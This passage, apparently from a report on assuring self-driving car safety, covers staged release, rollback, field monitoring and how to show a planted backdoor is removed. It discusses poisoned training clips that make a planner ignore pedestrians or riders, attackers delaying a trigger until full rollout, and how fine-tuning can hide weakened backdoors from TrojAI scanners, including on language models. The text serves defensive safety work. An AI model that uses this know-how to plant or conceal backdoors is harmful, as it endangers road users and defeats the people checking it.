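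A company can measure β by checking how often the second channel also misses an object that the first has missed. If lidar detects all 300 objects in a sample that the camera missed, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that β is below 1%. If the camera misses one object in 10,000, collecting 300 misses takes about three million objects, which is feasible for a large fleet. But if the reference labels come from the camera and lidar models themselves, an object that both missed is never counted. The company therefore needs a way to know which objects were present that is independent of both channels, such as a track test in which actors walk a known route.

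### Staged release and rollback

A company can limit the damage from an undetected fault by giving a new version to a few cars first. A fleet of Waymo's size drives about 3.8 million miles a week, so 1% of it drives about 38,000. How much such a trial reveals depends on how often the fault appears:

| Fault appears once in | Chance of seeing it in one week with 1% of the fleet | Chance in four weeks with 10% |
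|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 million miles | 4% | 78% |
| 100 million miles | 0.04% | 1.5% |

Staged release therefore works well against common faults but poorly against rare ones. An attacker can also wait until every car has the new version before using the trigger. The comparison is fairer if the trial cars are chosen at random and run on the same streets as the others, because weather and traffic then affect both groups equally.

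Someone also has to recognise a fault when it occurs. The company should count hard braking, near misses and traffic violations as well as crashes, separately for each kind of road user. Complaints from the public and recordings by other organisations are especially useful because they don't depend on the car's own perception.

*A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, extends the safety case to the period after release. It uses "defeaters", explicit objections to a safety claim that developers must either answer or openly accept as remaining risks. One could be "The labels may omit a kind of road user". If a report from the road supported that objection, developers would reopen the claim that perception is safe, even if the car still passed every earlier test.

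When monitoring finds a dangerous fault, the company can roll back to the previous version within hours or days. This works if the fault came from the latest change. If the corrupted clips entered the training data a year earlier, every version since then may have the same fault. The provenance records show how far back the company has to go. An older version may also lack safety improvements made since, so keeping the cars out of the affected situation may be safer than rolling back.

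Retraining can teach the new model the same fault if it uses drives recorded while the faulty version was in control as examples of good driving. The company should set those recordings aside until someone has checked them, and keep the ones that show the failure as test cases.

### Evidence that a fault is gone

Suppose a detector with a backdoor missed pedestrians in 94% of triggered cases, and after retraining it misses none in 100 triggered tests. By the 3/n rule, it could still miss up to 3%. If the trigger is at a spot the fleet passes 500 times a day with a pedestrian present, that would be up to 15 misses a day. More tests can lower this limit but never bring it to zero, so unless someone finds the cause, a company can show only that the fault has become rarer.

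To show that the fault is gone, the company has to identify the examples that caused it. It can then train the model twice in the same way, once with the suspect examples and once without, and repeat this with several random seeds. If the fault appears every time with the examples and never without them, the company has found the cause and can remove it. Finding most of the planted examples may be enough, because a model may not learn a backdoor from the few that remain.

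Clean models also fail, so a retrained model can't be expected never to fail, but it should do no worse than a model that never saw the planted clips. In the experiment by Shuai and colleagues, the clean planner drove on in 17.5% of the cases with a yellow rider. A developer would need roughly 3,900 cases for each model to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 20% from 17.5%. The tests should also include similar objects, since the backdoor in that experiment also affected yellow bicycles and riders in blue.

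A second search for triggers is weaker evidence than it seems, because fine-tuning makes reliable backdoors less reliable and so could hide one from a scanner without removing it. Reese and colleagues describe how TrojAI's scanners performed on backdoors that work only some of the time. On models that answer questions about a text, the scanners did almost as well as they had on reliable backdoors. On larger language models, the four best scanners had been perfect on reliable backdoors, but their results varied widely on a set that included 12 models with less reliable ones, and the worst was close to guessing.

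At least one violation after Waymo's school bus fix had a different immediate cause, so engineers cannot tell from a count of violations whether the original fault remained. They would have to replay each new incident with the old and new software to find out which decision went wrong.

A developer can also test how easily the backdoor returns. If the retrained model relearns it from five planted examples, while a model that never had it needs 50, some trace of the backdoor probably survived in the retrained model's weights. This test should use a copy that never goes into a car.
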